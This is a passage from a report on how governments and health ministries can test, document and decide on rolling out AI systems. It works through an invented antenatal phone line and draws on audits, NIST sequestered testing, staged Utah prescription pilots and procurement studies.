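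The evidence levels also don't cover where a test took place. An outside laboratory could show at E5b that the line hands over calls correctly, but the handover could still fail in a district with no nurse on duty. The card needs to record the test's location as well as the strength of the evidence.

### What the clinical reporting standards ask for

Medical researchers have long had checklists of what a study must disclose, and Pant and colleagues recommend following them when the stakes are high. Of the two most relevant here, *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers models that predict a patient's present or future condition, like Epic's, and STARD-AI (2025) covers diagnostic tests, such as software that looks for tuberculosis in an X-ray. STARD-AI extends STARD, an older checklist that, according to *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred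 diagnostic test accuracy studies*, did not address the problems particular to AI.

Both ask researchers to state where the data came from, whom they included and left out, how they established the right answer, and how uncertain the results are. In the sepsis case, a reader who knew how Epic had defined sepsis could have spotted the weakness in its first test without any new data. Wong and colleagues followed TRIPOD+AI, and their paper gives their definition of sepsis and the share of cases they excluded at each hospital, so a reader can work out the 42%.

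Neither checklist was written for a telephone line that answers questions, but some of their items still apply. One STARD item covers whether the people who decided the right answer already knew the result of the test they were checking. For the antenatal line, the midwife should write down what a caller needs before hearing the line's reply, because she is more likely to accept a fluent wrong answer if she hears it first.

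A study can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist and still be poor, since a researcher can fully disclose a bad definition. Someone with training has to judge the disclosures. The checklists are also long. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* names the length of STARD-AI as a possible barrier to its use. A ministry could ask for a completed checklist in the supporting documents, have an adviser read it, and put only the most important facts on the card.

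For the invented line, the evidence entry might become: "Release 2.1 was piloted in one district from March to May 2026. Release 2.3 has been tested only on recordings of the pilot calls. The vendor chose the clinics, and a midwife hired by the ministry marked the answers. Health outcomes were not measured." A committee could learn more from these 40 or so words than from "pilot validated".

### Why it matters who ran the test

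A vendor gains from a good result and can usually get one without lying. It can choose easy sites, pick a generous definition of success, or run several pilots and report the best. Suppose a line truly succeeds in 78% of calls at every site, and the vendor runs five pilots of 100 calls each. On average, the best of the five will show about 83% by chance. A buyer who sees only that pilot cannot correct for the other four. The buyer usually won't find a second opinion either, because most public benchmark results have been reported by only one party.

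The buyer can run the test instead, as Michigan did. Buyers know their own patients or callers and have to live with a bad purchase. But they aren't neutral either, because an official who pushed for the line, or a donor who has already announced it, may not want to hear that it failed.

An independent laboratory has less at stake in a single purchase, though one that depends on vendors' fees has a reason to please them. It would be better for the buyer or donor to choose and pay the tester, and for everyone to agree before the test to publish the results whatever they are.

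Audits are not always published. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) describes an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for welfare risk. The auditors found that the system in practice detected poverty, and that it often scored children who were not in its training data. They delivered their report in March 2020, but nobody has released it. A second audit, of a national system that matches job seekers to vacancies, also remains unpublished.

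Galdon Clavell and Magaard count fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia. On the strictest definition, they count ten to fifteen. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 known algorithms. In the UK, by contrast, a government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance of some kind. Galdon Clavell and Magaard blame a lack of funded demand more than a lack of skill, because no major funder of AI in these regions makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. They published the paper through Eticas Foundation, which carries out such audits and would benefit from more demand for them. Even so, a ministry in most of these countries will struggle to find a local laboratory with a track record.

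An outside tester also needs access. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access, so it published its method and human rights findings instead. Buyers can secure this access in the contract.

### Keeping the test data secret

In sequestered testing, a neutral host keeps the test questions hidden from vendors. Each vendor submits its software, and the host runs it on the hidden data and returns a score. This prevents the leakage that can inflate a reference result, and every vendor takes the same test.

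The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme of this kind in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider supplies an unreleased dataset and a task that matters in its field, and learns how leading models perform on it. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others. NIST plans to publish the scores with measures of uncertainty.

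A health ministry could in principle supply recorded antenatal calls and let NIST do the testing, but in practice it will have to wait. The programme started with results from a single model on three tests, which concern quantum dots, genomic data and events in videos. In the early phases, NIST will choose data providers partly by how easy their tests are to add. The ministry would also need a legal basis for sending recordings of pregnant women to a foreign government agency, even one that promises to protect the recordings.

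NIST's *FAQs* warn that readers should not expect results on its tasks to carry over to new data, and that a result is not an endorsement of a product. The programme tests models rather than whole systems such as the antenatal line.

A national laboratory could copy the idea on a smaller scale by keeping a few hundred local calls secret and running each bidder's line on them. But if a line sends each question to a commercial language model over the internet, the hidden questions leave the laboratory during the first test. The laboratory would then need either a promise from the model's supplier not to keep the questions or a fresh set of calls for each round of bidding.

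### Who controls the test, and who controls the machines?

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, looked at who had control in twelve AI evaluation projects concerning Africa. They separate *design authority*, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, which is control over the computing power, data, funding and access to models. The combinations have names:

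| Evaluator controls the design? | Evaluator controls the infrastructure? | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes, or partly | Constrained independence | Sunbird AI's speech recognition study in Uganda |
| Yes | No | Dependent innovation | AfroBench, a test covering 64 African languages |
| No, or partly | No | Extractive collaboration | Kenya's part in international joint tests |
| No | Yes | Execution without design | The EU AI Office's part in a joint test |

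The last combination did not occur in the twelve projects, only in joint tests by government AI safety institutes.

In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore's institute ran the tasks on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on which model did the scoring, and Kiswahili was among the three languages with the most disagreement. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring, though the records can't show that this lack of control caused the errors.

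Only two of the twelve projects, Sunbird AI's and SAfriSenti (a South African study of tweets), reached a high level of independence, and both controlled their design and infrastructure. Evaluators who controlled only the design reached partial independence at most. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. They also worked from public documents, which may understate what the junior partners did. Canada had a role much like Kenya's in the joint tests, so national wealth doesn't explain the pattern on its own.

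A ministry can end up in a similar position. If it writes excellent test questions but the vendor runs them and sends back the scores, the ministry has to trust the vendor's account. The remedy is fairly simple for a telephone line, because the ministry's own tester can dial the number, play the recordings and have a midwife mark the replies. The vendor still controls the software and might treat known test calls differently, so some calls should come from ordinary phones at ordinary hours.

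Independent testers also need to be able to test each new release, because a test of release 2.3 will be out of date when the vendor ships release 2.4. All twelve projects ran on grants, credits or other resources with an end date, and none documented a permanent team with its own computing power and several years of funding.

### What an independent test costs

Adan and colleagues report amounts of computing more often than sums of money, and some of the amounts are small. Sunbird AI used about 20 hours of high-end graphics processor time to train its speech recognisers and test them on 6,910 samples. A Spanish team used a single consumer graphics card to train fetal ultrasound software, which it tested on 120 patients in five African countries. SAfriSenti had no dedicated funding and relied on university computers, some paid cloud services and volunteers to label the tweets.

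People's time is likely to cost more than computing. In the second of the joint tests, human annotators checked the scoring of more than 6,000 translated prompts. For the antenatal line, if a midwife needs five minutes to mark a call, marking the stress test's 1,200 calls would take 100 hours, or 200 if a second midwife also marked every call. Recording the callers and travelling to the clinics would add to that.

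Public budgets for this work are small. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, and less than half of one percent of it goes to oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That is at most about $21 million to cover all public AI systems in the country. A ministry with a small budget could pay for one small test that it controls, such as 300 new calls in the district where it expects the line to perform worst, and rely on the vendor's figures for the rest.

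## How do test results become a rollout recommendation?

The rollout recommendation is the only entry still blank on the antenatal line's card. The ministry knows how the line performed, for which callers, and who ran the tests, but it still has to decide whether to switch the line on and for whom.

Pant and colleagues offer four verdicts but don't define them. These working definitions fit the names:

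- **Not ready.** Nobody should rely on the system yet, even under supervision.
- **Pilot only.** A limited number of people may use it for its real purpose, for a fixed time, while staff check its output closely enough to catch mistakes.
- **Constrained rollout.** The system can go into ordinary service, but only for the users, sites or tasks where its results are good enough.
- **Scale candidate.** The results justify extending it to new places, with a check in each.

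The proposal also gives no rule for turning test results into a rollout recommendation, so two honest testers could look at 92%, 78% and 61% and recommend different things.

### When do results settle a decision?

According to Mansouri and Arai's *Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026), a test records enough to base a decision on only if situations with the same test results always call for the same action.

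Suppose two telephone lines have identical cards. Each succeeds in 61 of 100 calls for its worst-served group, and both cards list "hand over to a nurse" as the way failures are handled. Line A passes 35 of its 39 failed calls to a nurse and answers 4 wrongly, while line B passes only 4 to a nurse and answers 35 wrongly. A ministry with enough nurses could reasonably let this group use line A, but it should keep them off line B. No rule can give the right verdict for both lines from the cards alone, because identical cards would have to produce different verdicts.

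In symbols, let *E*(*s*) be the evidence about a situation *s*, and *D*(*s*) the right action in it. The evidence settles the decision if there is a rule *φ* such that *D*(*s*) = *φ*(*E*(*s*)) for every *s*, or *D* = *φ* ∘ *E* for short. The theorem is that such a rule exists exactly when situations with the same evidence always call for the same action. The proof has two short halves:

- If the rule exists and *E*(A) = *E*(B), then *D*(A) = *φ*(*E*(A)) = *φ*(*E*(B)) = *D*(B), so the same evidence always leads to the same action.
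- If the same evidence always calls for the same action, anyone can build the rule by listing each possible set of results next to its action.

Mansouri and Arai call all the situations that share one set of results a *fiber*. A fiber is *mixed* if the right action differs among its situations, as with lines A and B.

No index or average calculated from the card's entries can therefore distinguish line A from line B. The ministry needs new evidence, in this case the number of wrong answers. The "situation" also includes the buyer. The same line may suit a district with nurses on duty and be dangerous in a district without them, so a vendor can't print a verdict on the card that holds for every customer.

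### How often the evidence falls short

Mansouri and Arai's figures illustrate the problem with real data, but they come mostly from studies of chemicals and materials, so they are not an estimate of how many benchmark cards would leave a decision open.

The researchers used seven tests from Tox21, a public collection of laboratory tests on chemicals, as evidence for a decision that depended on an eighth test. The eighth test checks whether a compound activates p53, a protein involved in the response to DNA damage. They report that 97.9% of the fibers (groups of compounds with the same seven results) were mixed, meaning they included both compounds that activate p53 and compounds that don't. The researchers also took AI models' predictions of formation energy from JARVIS, a public collection of materials data. They asked whether these predictions settled whether a material's band gap, which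 affects how it conducts electricity, is above a threshold. For the median model, the predictions settled none of the cases.

They then compared two policies on data they had held back. The first was to make every decision from the existing evidence. The second was to decide only when similar past cases all agreed, and to measure the missing property in the remaining cases.

| | Tox21 | JARVIS |
|---|---|---|
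| Wrong decisions, existing evidence only | 1.19% | 20.3% |
| Cases the cautious policy decided at once | 0.66% | 2.46% |
| Wrong decisions, cautious policy | 0.027% | 0.128% |
| Cautious policy is cheaper if one measurement costs less than | 1.18% of a wrong decision | 20.7% of a wrong decision |

The Tox21 column shows how strict the theorem is. A single exception makes even a large fiber mixed, so nearly every fiber was mixed although decisions from the existing evidence were wrong only 1.19% of the time. A ministry that insisted on evidence with no exceptions would never buy anything. But the 1.19% makes the seven tests look more useful than they are. The best rule based on them made about 85% as many errors as giving every compound the more common answer, which is rarely wrong because few compounds activate p53.

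The cautious policy measured the deciding property directly in over 97% of cases, so the large fall in errors is less impressive than it looks. The last row is more useful to a buyer. It shows that the extra measurements were worth paying for only if a wrong decision cost at least 85 times as much as a measurement for Tox21, or at least five times as much for JARVIS.

Another experiment compared extra measurements for 187 materials. One settled 72.0% of the cases, with wrong decisions in 0.54%. Another, which closely resembled the original benchmark, settled 15.1%, with wrong decisions in 3.69%. The comparison was rather one-sided, because the first measurement was a second calculation of the band gap itself and the second was the formation energy with random noise added. Still, vendors can make the same poor choice by adding tests that closely resemble the original benchmark. For example,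 another thousand calls from a quiet office won't help a ministry decide if it is worried about the hill clinic.

More precise testing doesn't fix this either. In a simulation where the benchmark had no measurement error, it settled only 45.4% of cases in the hardest setting, because the decision depended partly on something the benchmark didn't measure.

### Adding up the scores

The simplest way to reach a recommendation is a weighted total, in which the buyer multiplies each result by its importance and adds up the products. The table compares the antenatal line with another invented line that is worse under normal conditions but steadier.

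| | Antenatal line | Steadier line |
|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 92% | 84% |
| Difficult conditions | 78% | 76% |
| Worst group | 61% | 70% |
| Total with equal weights | 77.0 | 76.7 |
| Total with half the weight on the worst group | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| Floors of 75% under stress and 65% for the worst group | Misses one | Meets both |

When test results are combined into a weighted total, the winner depends on the weights, and nobody can say that one set is correct. A total also lets good results in a quiet office offset bad ones at the hill clinic, even though the office results don't help the clinic's callers.

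*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) describes software that helps a company decide whether to release a new version of an application built on a language model. The software combines task success, policy compliance, faithfulness to sources, search quality, cost and speed into a total score, with weights that depend on the company's priorities. Policy compliance gets 25% of the weight when the company puts risk first and 15% when it puts speed first. The software also blocks any version that fails policy compliance, whatever its total score.

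Maiorano tested the gate by altering the instructions of a system that sorts customer-support tickets. One altered version sent 35% of tickets to the right queue, up from 28%, and it completed slightly more tasks and ran slightly faster. But its policy compliance fell from 97% to 88%, and the gate rejected it. The differences are small, since on 60 tickets they amount to about four more sorted correctly and five more policy failures. A company that looked only at sorting accuracy would still have released the worse version.

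A ministry shouldn't copy the way the harness's gates compare each version with the one before, because a version can then pass by being no worse than a poor predecessor. The existing ticket system completed only 27% of its tasks. In a separate run on the same kind of tickets, a simple text classifier with no language model picked the right queue 50% of the time, while GPT-4.1 managed about 30%. A buyer needs minimum scores that don't depend on the vendor's previous release.

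The harness also leaves missing measures out of the total and rescales the remaining weights. If a benchmark card did the same, a vendor could raise the antenatal line's equal-weight total from 77 to 85 by hiding the worst-subgroup result. Maiorano lists the missing measures next to the score, which helps, but a buyer should also treat a missing result as a floor the vendor hasn't met.

### Why the floors have to come first

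Under the rule in *MERCI Cards* (Komarla and Szymanski, 2026), a team may release a system only if its average score meets a threshold and its score on each quality meets a floor. The team sets the threshold and floors, and should do so before it sees any scores.

They tried the rule on Redo.io, a non-profit that Komarla founded. Its software drafts reports for defence lawyers in California on racial disparities in sentencing. An AI judge and three human experts scored 30 reports on nine qualities, from 0 to 1. The AI judge's scores averaged 0.92 and the experts' averaged 0.88, so the system looked ready on averages alone.

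Komarla and Szymanski nevertheless recorded no release. They admit they set no minimum scores in advance, but calculate that the system would have missed a minimum of 0.80 on two qualities. The AI judge gave it 0.74 for comparing statistical methods and 0.75 for stating the limits of the data. The team did not rely on the human scores because agreement among the experts was only 0.08, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

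On three other qualities, the experts' average rounded to 0.80. If the human scores counted, two of the nine qualities would fail with a floor of 0.80, and five would fail with a floor of 0.81. Either floor would look reasonable on paper, so someone who had already seen the scores could choose whichever suited them.

### Pass, fail or unresolved

Floors set in advance can still lead to the wrong decision by chance. Suppose a line truly succeeds in 70% of calls for each of twelve groups, and the floor is 65%. With 100 calls per group, each group has about a 12% chance of scoring below 65. The chance that at least one of the twelve does is about 77%, so the ministry would usually reject a line that meets its standard for every group. A group with a true rate of 61%, below the floor, would still score 65 or more nearly a quarter of the time.

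A result passes if its whole confidence interval is at or above the floor, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is unresolved, and the buyer needs more data.

Rahman uses a similar outcome in his test of synthetic Pashto voices, where one gate checks whether a voice is speaking Pashto. A voice passes if two automatic detectors each label at least 90% of its recordings as Pashto. Below 50%, it is probably speaking another language. If the share is in between or the detectors disagree, the result is unresolved and native listeners decide. Neither detector ever labeled more than 11.5% of recordings from an Urdu voice, included as a check, as Pashto. But for one of Microsoft's Pashto voices, one detector labeled 98% of the recordings as Pashto and the other labeled 65% of the same set. Reporting only the average, about 82%, would have hidden the disagreement.

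Rahman's results also show how easily people can apply a rule unevenly. On one set of sentences, the same detector labelled 82% of recordings as Pashto for both a cloned voice from OmniVoice and Microsoft's Latifa voice. The results table marks the cloned voice as unresolved but not Microsoft's.

Some measures shouldn't have a minimum passing score. Rahman reports how many words a speech recogniser gets wrong for each voice, but doesn't use the figure to pass or fail a voice. The recogniser got 48% of words wrong in recordings of real people and only 24% in the best synthetic voice, because synthetic speech has no background noise. A requirement to match the human recordings would therefore be far too easy to meet.

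The unresolved outcome lets a vendor avoid a fail by testing very little. If a group made only 20 calls and half of them failed, the interval would run from 30% to 70%, which includes the 65% floor. The buyer should therefore treat an unresolved floor as one the vendor has not yet met.

### How the cost of errors should set the floors

A real ministry would need to justify its floors. It could start by comparing the harm a wrong answer could do with the cost of having a nurse take the call.

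Suppose a nurse's time costs *N* per call and a wrong answer costs *W* on average, including the harm to the caller. If the line is right in a share *a* of the calls it answers, letting it answer costs (1 − *a*) × *W* per call on average, ignoring the small cost of running the software. This is less than the cost of a nurse only if

*a* > 1 − *N*/*W*

If a nurse costs $2 per call and a wrong answer costs $20, the antenatal line needs to be right in more than 90% of the calls it answers. If a wrong answer costs $100, it needs to be right in more than 98%. Under difficult conditions, the line was right in 92% of the calls it answered, so it would meet the first requirement but not the second. To choose between them, the ministry has to decide how bad a wrong answer is. Putting a price on harm to a pregnant woman is unpleasant, but any decision about the rollout implies a price, even if the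 ministry refuses to work it out.

The formula assumes that a nurse is available and gives the right answer. If callers currently have nobody to ask, the ministry should compare the line with what they do now, and a lower floor may be defensible. The ministry should be careful about lowering it, because a confident wrong answer can be worse than none if it persuades someone to stay at home.

The ministry's 75% floor under stress applies to the overall success rate, which counts an unneeded handover and a wrong answer as equally bad. It would be better to add a limit on wrong answers, which made up 7% of the stressed calls. Because the ministry has already seen that figure, a limit chosen for these calls would raise the same suspicion as a floor set after the results were known. The ministry should therefore set the limit before the next round of calls and apply it to that round.

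### A staged rollout in Utah

In October 2026, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which its AI issues first prescriptions for acne. The one-year programme covers mild to moderate cases, and patients with severe acne go to a doctor (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) includes the company's description of the pilot's stages.

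| Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | Four weeks |
| Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or side effect | None given |

To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. In the card's terms, the first 500 patients are in a pilot, and later patients are in a constrained rollout. The company set these minimum requirements before the results came in, and supervision decreases in stages.

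The samples are small, though. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate would run from about 89% to 98%. Even if no serious events occurred among *n* patients, the true rate could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at 95% confidence, which is about 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm. On an antenatal line with 10,000 calls a month, a rate of 0.6% would mean 60 dangerous answers a month. Physicians are also more likely to agree with the AI if they see its prescription before forming their own opinion.

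Utah's agreement with its partners, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain rules for a company but states that it does not endorse or approve the company's use of AI. Buyers elsewhere shouldn't treat the state's permission as a test result.

### Who should make the recommendation?

An earlier Utah pilot shows what can go wrong when people disagree about who should decide. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has renewed prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions. The pilot has a similar structure but larger stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' cases as they happen and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*.

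According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can't approve a pilot by itself and has to work with the agency that regulates the industry concerned. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in an April letter that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards. In the letter, the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The early results, published in May, may not have reassured the board much, since they rest on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

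Pant and colleagues don't say who should fill in the recommendation on a benchmark card. The vendor is the worst choice, because it earns more from "scale candidate" than from "pilot only". An independent tester can judge the results but may not know local facts that can change the recommendation, such as whether a hill clinic has a nurse on Tuesdays.

It would make sense for the ministry to set the floors before the test, with advice from midwives and people like those who will call. The tester would then mark each floor as passed, failed or unresolved. A named ministry official would choose the verdict and explain in writing any departure from the rule agreed beforehand. Komarla and Szymanski describe a threshold as "a number somebody has to defend", which is a good argument for naming that person on the card.

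### Completing the invented card

Before the test, the ministry set minimum scores of 75% under difficult conditions and 65% for the worst-served group. The tester can now compare the results with these minimums.

| Floor | Result | 95% interval | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% under difficult conditions | 78% | About 76% to 80% | Pass |
| 65% for the worst group | 61% | 47% to 74%, corrected for choosing the lowest group | Unresolved |

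The pass is narrow. If only 60 people had made the 1,200 calls, with the modest correlation assumed in earlier examples, the interval would widen to about 74% to 82%, and it would also be unclear whether this floor was met.

The ministry could justify a **constrained rollout**, in which the line serves every group except the one with the worst results, callers who speak language A at the hill clinic. Those callers would go straight to a nurse. If the twelve groups call equally often, this would send nurses about 830 of every 10,000 calls. The line would have to identify each caller's language and clinic before answering, and it may not be able to.

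Even with one group left out, two more would have to wait under a strict rule. They scored 72% and 74%, which is above the floor, but their corrected intervals also include 65%. Only the nine groups at 81% pass outright. The ministry could reasonably admit the two middle groups while a nurse checks a sample of their calls, but it should write this exception down. Otherwise a vendor could make almost any product pass by leaving out the people it serves badly.

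The case for **pilot only** is stronger here because the ministry is buying release 2.3, which has handled only recordings. The pilot with real callers used release 2.1. If it had used release 2.3, a constrained rollout would be defensible.

The most useful extra data would be 300 new calls in language A from the hill clinic. This group would pass with 212 or more successes (about 71%) and fail with 178 or fewer (about 59%). Any result in between, such as the 201 successes in the earlier retest example, would be unresolved. If the group's true rate is 61%, 300 calls have only about a 30% chance of producing a clear fail, and the tester would need roughly 1,100 calls for an 80% chance.

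Marking 1,100 calls may not be worth the money. It would take the midwife more than 90 hours, and the difference between 61% and 65% is about 33 failed calls a month for this group. Fixing the clinic's poor phone signal might be cheaper.

The ministry can collect the 300 calls during the pilot by borrowing from the first stage in Utah. A nurse would listen to each of these calls and take over if the line went wrong, and the tester would count a rescued call as a failure. The last entry on the card could then read:

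> Release 2.3 should be used in a **pilot only**, in one district for three months. It passed the 75% stress floor on recordings, but whether it meets the 65% worst-group floor is unresolved. During the pilot, a nurse listens to all language A calls from the hill clinic. The release can move to constrained rollout if live calls pass the 75% floor. That rollout will include language A at the hill clinic only if at least 212 of 300 new calls succeed; otherwise, a nurse will keep taking language A calls there. The head of maternal health is the responsible official.

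## Can non-technical buyers understand and use such a card?

Nobody appears to have published a study in which real buyers used the card that Pant and colleagues propose. The completed card for the antenatal line is demanding, because a committee has to turn three success rates, a corrected confidence interval and an "unresolved" floor into a decision about a telephone service. The closest evidence comes from interviews with officials who buy AI, small studies of other cards, and an American rule that made software companies give hospitals similar information.

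### How officials handle technical figures now

*Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 employees of seven US cities who work on technology purchasing or oversight. Some of the cities had begun asking vendors for performance figures, but staff often didn't know what to do with them. One privacy manager said her department could ask for R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the real data, but couldn't tell whether the number was good. She and others wanted clear thresholds, which the existing guidance deliberately leaves to each city. Some participants wanted an outside body to vet products for them.

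Most of the 19 participants worked in IT or innovation departments, and the sample leans towards large cities. A rural health ministry's purchasing committee would probably find the figures even harder to understand.

"61 of 100 calls" is easier to understand than R-squared because a reader can picture a failed call. But Jennifer would still need the floor to judge whether 61 is good enough, and the proposed card has no field for it. Each result should have its floor beside it, as in "61%; minimum 65%; unresolved".

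Without a stated standard, committee members may each invent their own. In one city, ten evaluators score every proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then meet to choose three vendors for a demonstration. One evaluator might consider a result of 61% a disaster, while another considers it decent for a difficult clinic.

Even a buyer who understands the evidence may not be able to act on it. One IT director could reject a product whose vendor called basic performance information "proprietary" because her city required a review before any purchase. Reviewers in some other cities could not block purchases, which went ahead even when vendors fell short. Staff also acquired many AI tools outside the usual process, by buying them with a purchasing card, accepting them free or joining another government's contract. If vendors supplied benchmark cards only in formal bids, buyers would not get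 one for any of these tools.

British buyers seem to have similar trouble. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) summarises a half-day workshop that the technology trade association held in March with vendors, buyers, lawyers and others. It reports that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement professionals don't know how to interpret them. This finding rests on the impressions of participants, including vendors, rather than on a survey. Model cards are also mostly written for technical readers, so the finding doesn't show that buyers would ignore a card written for them. It does suggest that vendors will feel little pressure to produce any card until buyers learn to ask for one.

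### Small studies of other cards

Sokol and colleagues tested their BenchmarkCards, which describe benchmarks rather than products, in interviews of 30 to 45 minutes with ten people: six PhD students, two postdoctoral researchers, a designer and a technical-sales engineer. The participants liked the short, structured format, but the researchers didn't check whether the cards led anyone to choose a better benchmark. All ten had experience of evaluating AI models, so the study provides little evidence about procurement staff.

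One of its findings may still apply here. More than half of the participants asked for concrete examples and direct comparisons with similar benchmarks. The antenatal card could include one typical failure, such as a caller who said "I am not bleeding" and received advice about bleeding. A midwife on the committee could judge that failure at once, without knowing about word error rates.

The same project shows that a clear card can be inaccurate. A language model drafted the cards from published papers, and 25 benchmark authors commented on the cards for their own work. Only ten said everything was correct or needed just minor clarification. Others corrected details such as the size of the dataset or how people had labelled it. A reader of a clear card would have no reason to suspect these mistakes.

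Reuel and colleagues came closer to the intended audience when they interviewed 12 people, five of whom worked in policy, about Evaluation Cards between February and April 2026. All five said policy readers need clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical details. The researchers therefore built two views of the same record. The research view shows which settings are missing, and the default summary view shows the same gap as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

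The antenatal card could use similar wording:

| Technical entry | Plain wording |
|---|---|
| Stressed result: 78% | On noisy or weak lines, about 2 calls in 10 fail |
| Worst-subgroup result: 61%, interval 47–74% | For language A callers at the hill clinic, about 4 calls in 10 fail; the true figure could be anywhere from a quarter to a half |
| 65% floor: unresolved | There were too few test calls to tell whether this group gets the minimum service |
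| Release 2.3: lab only | The version on sale has handled recordings but no real callers |

Nobody has tested this wording on a committee. The interviewees in the Evaluation Cards study were generally positive about what they saw, and one said it saved time, but the researchers have not yet run systematic usability tests.

Plain language doesn't prevent every misreading. The EvalEval Coalition, which produces Evaluation Cards, also publishes a guide called *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* that lists what a reader can responsibly conclude. Under the guide, a policymaker may report what share of a model's results came from independent testers, but should not call the model the safest or treat a missing result as a low score. The designers evidently expected readers to make these mistakes even with a summary. A benchmark card could include its own warning, such as "These results do not cover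 districts without a nurse on duty."

Buyers may also care most about cost. In interviews for the *Next-Billion AI Index* (2026), a tool for comparing AI products for users in developing countries, ten technical experts named cost-effectiveness among their most important considerations, while only four named trustworthiness and ethics. City employees also told Johnson and colleagues that cost was central to their decisions. The proposed card omits price, so a committee will have to read it alongside other documents.

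### What vendors write when a government asks

The best evidence from actual purchasing concerns the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions about an AI product. A coalition of US state and local governments created it for procurement, and more than 300 public organisations have used it. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from the public sector.

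Vendors described what their products were for much better than how well they worked. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score, on a scale of 1 to 3, for explaining the intended use and its limits. But 21 forms contained no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number.

The numbers vendors did give were hard to use. One claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. Another reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70% to 90%. A buyer would want to know that, but it doesn't show whether the reports were correct. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so buyers couldn't compare products on the same test.

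The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, and some vendors treated the form as an advertisement. Vendors also worried that competitors would obtain technical details through public records requests. Those who had built on another company's model often couldn't answer questions about that model.

Officials wanted different things from the form. One finance specialist wanted to know how the AI would solve the problem and had no interest in how it worked. Others wanted evidence about training data and risks. A workflow metric should suit the finance specialist because it is close to what the buyer is paying for.

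Kuehnert and colleagues see the FactSheet as a way for governments to start a conversation, and conclude that it shouldn't be the basis for a rigorous technical evaluation. For example, one vendor answered a question about poor operating conditions by writing that results "totally depend on the use case". An official could follow up by describing the city's own use and asking for results.

A benchmark card should do better on some of these points. Buyers can easily see when a box marked "stressed result" is empty, whereas vendors can fill an open text box with pleasant generalities. An independent tester can also complete most of the card. But if vendors fill in their own cards and display them in a public catalogue, they will have the same reasons to leave out bad results as they do now.

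### The American rule on predictive health software

For a short time, US regulators required something like a card for many AI tools in hospitals. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a voluntary certification programme for health record software. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, so ONC could reach almost every hospital by changing the certification criteria.

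From January 2025, a rule called HTI-1 required certified software that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, to give users 31 pieces of information about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists what they covered, including who built and paid for the tool, which patients it was for, its known risks, its training data, and how the developer had validated it. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks. The information became known as a "model card", although it was meant for the software's users rather than for AI researchers.

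In December 2025, ONC proposed to abolish the model card requirement, less than a year after it began. The proposal, HTI-5, would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven (Covington, *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program*, 2026). According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, ONC said that nobody had demonstrated the cards' clinical usefulness and that removing them fitted the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

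The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the model cards to nutrition labels in a letter about the proposal. The comparison is only partly apt. A laboratory can measure the salt in a packet of biscuits and get the same answer whichever shop sold it, but a predictive tool's accuracy is harder to check and can differ between hospitals, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

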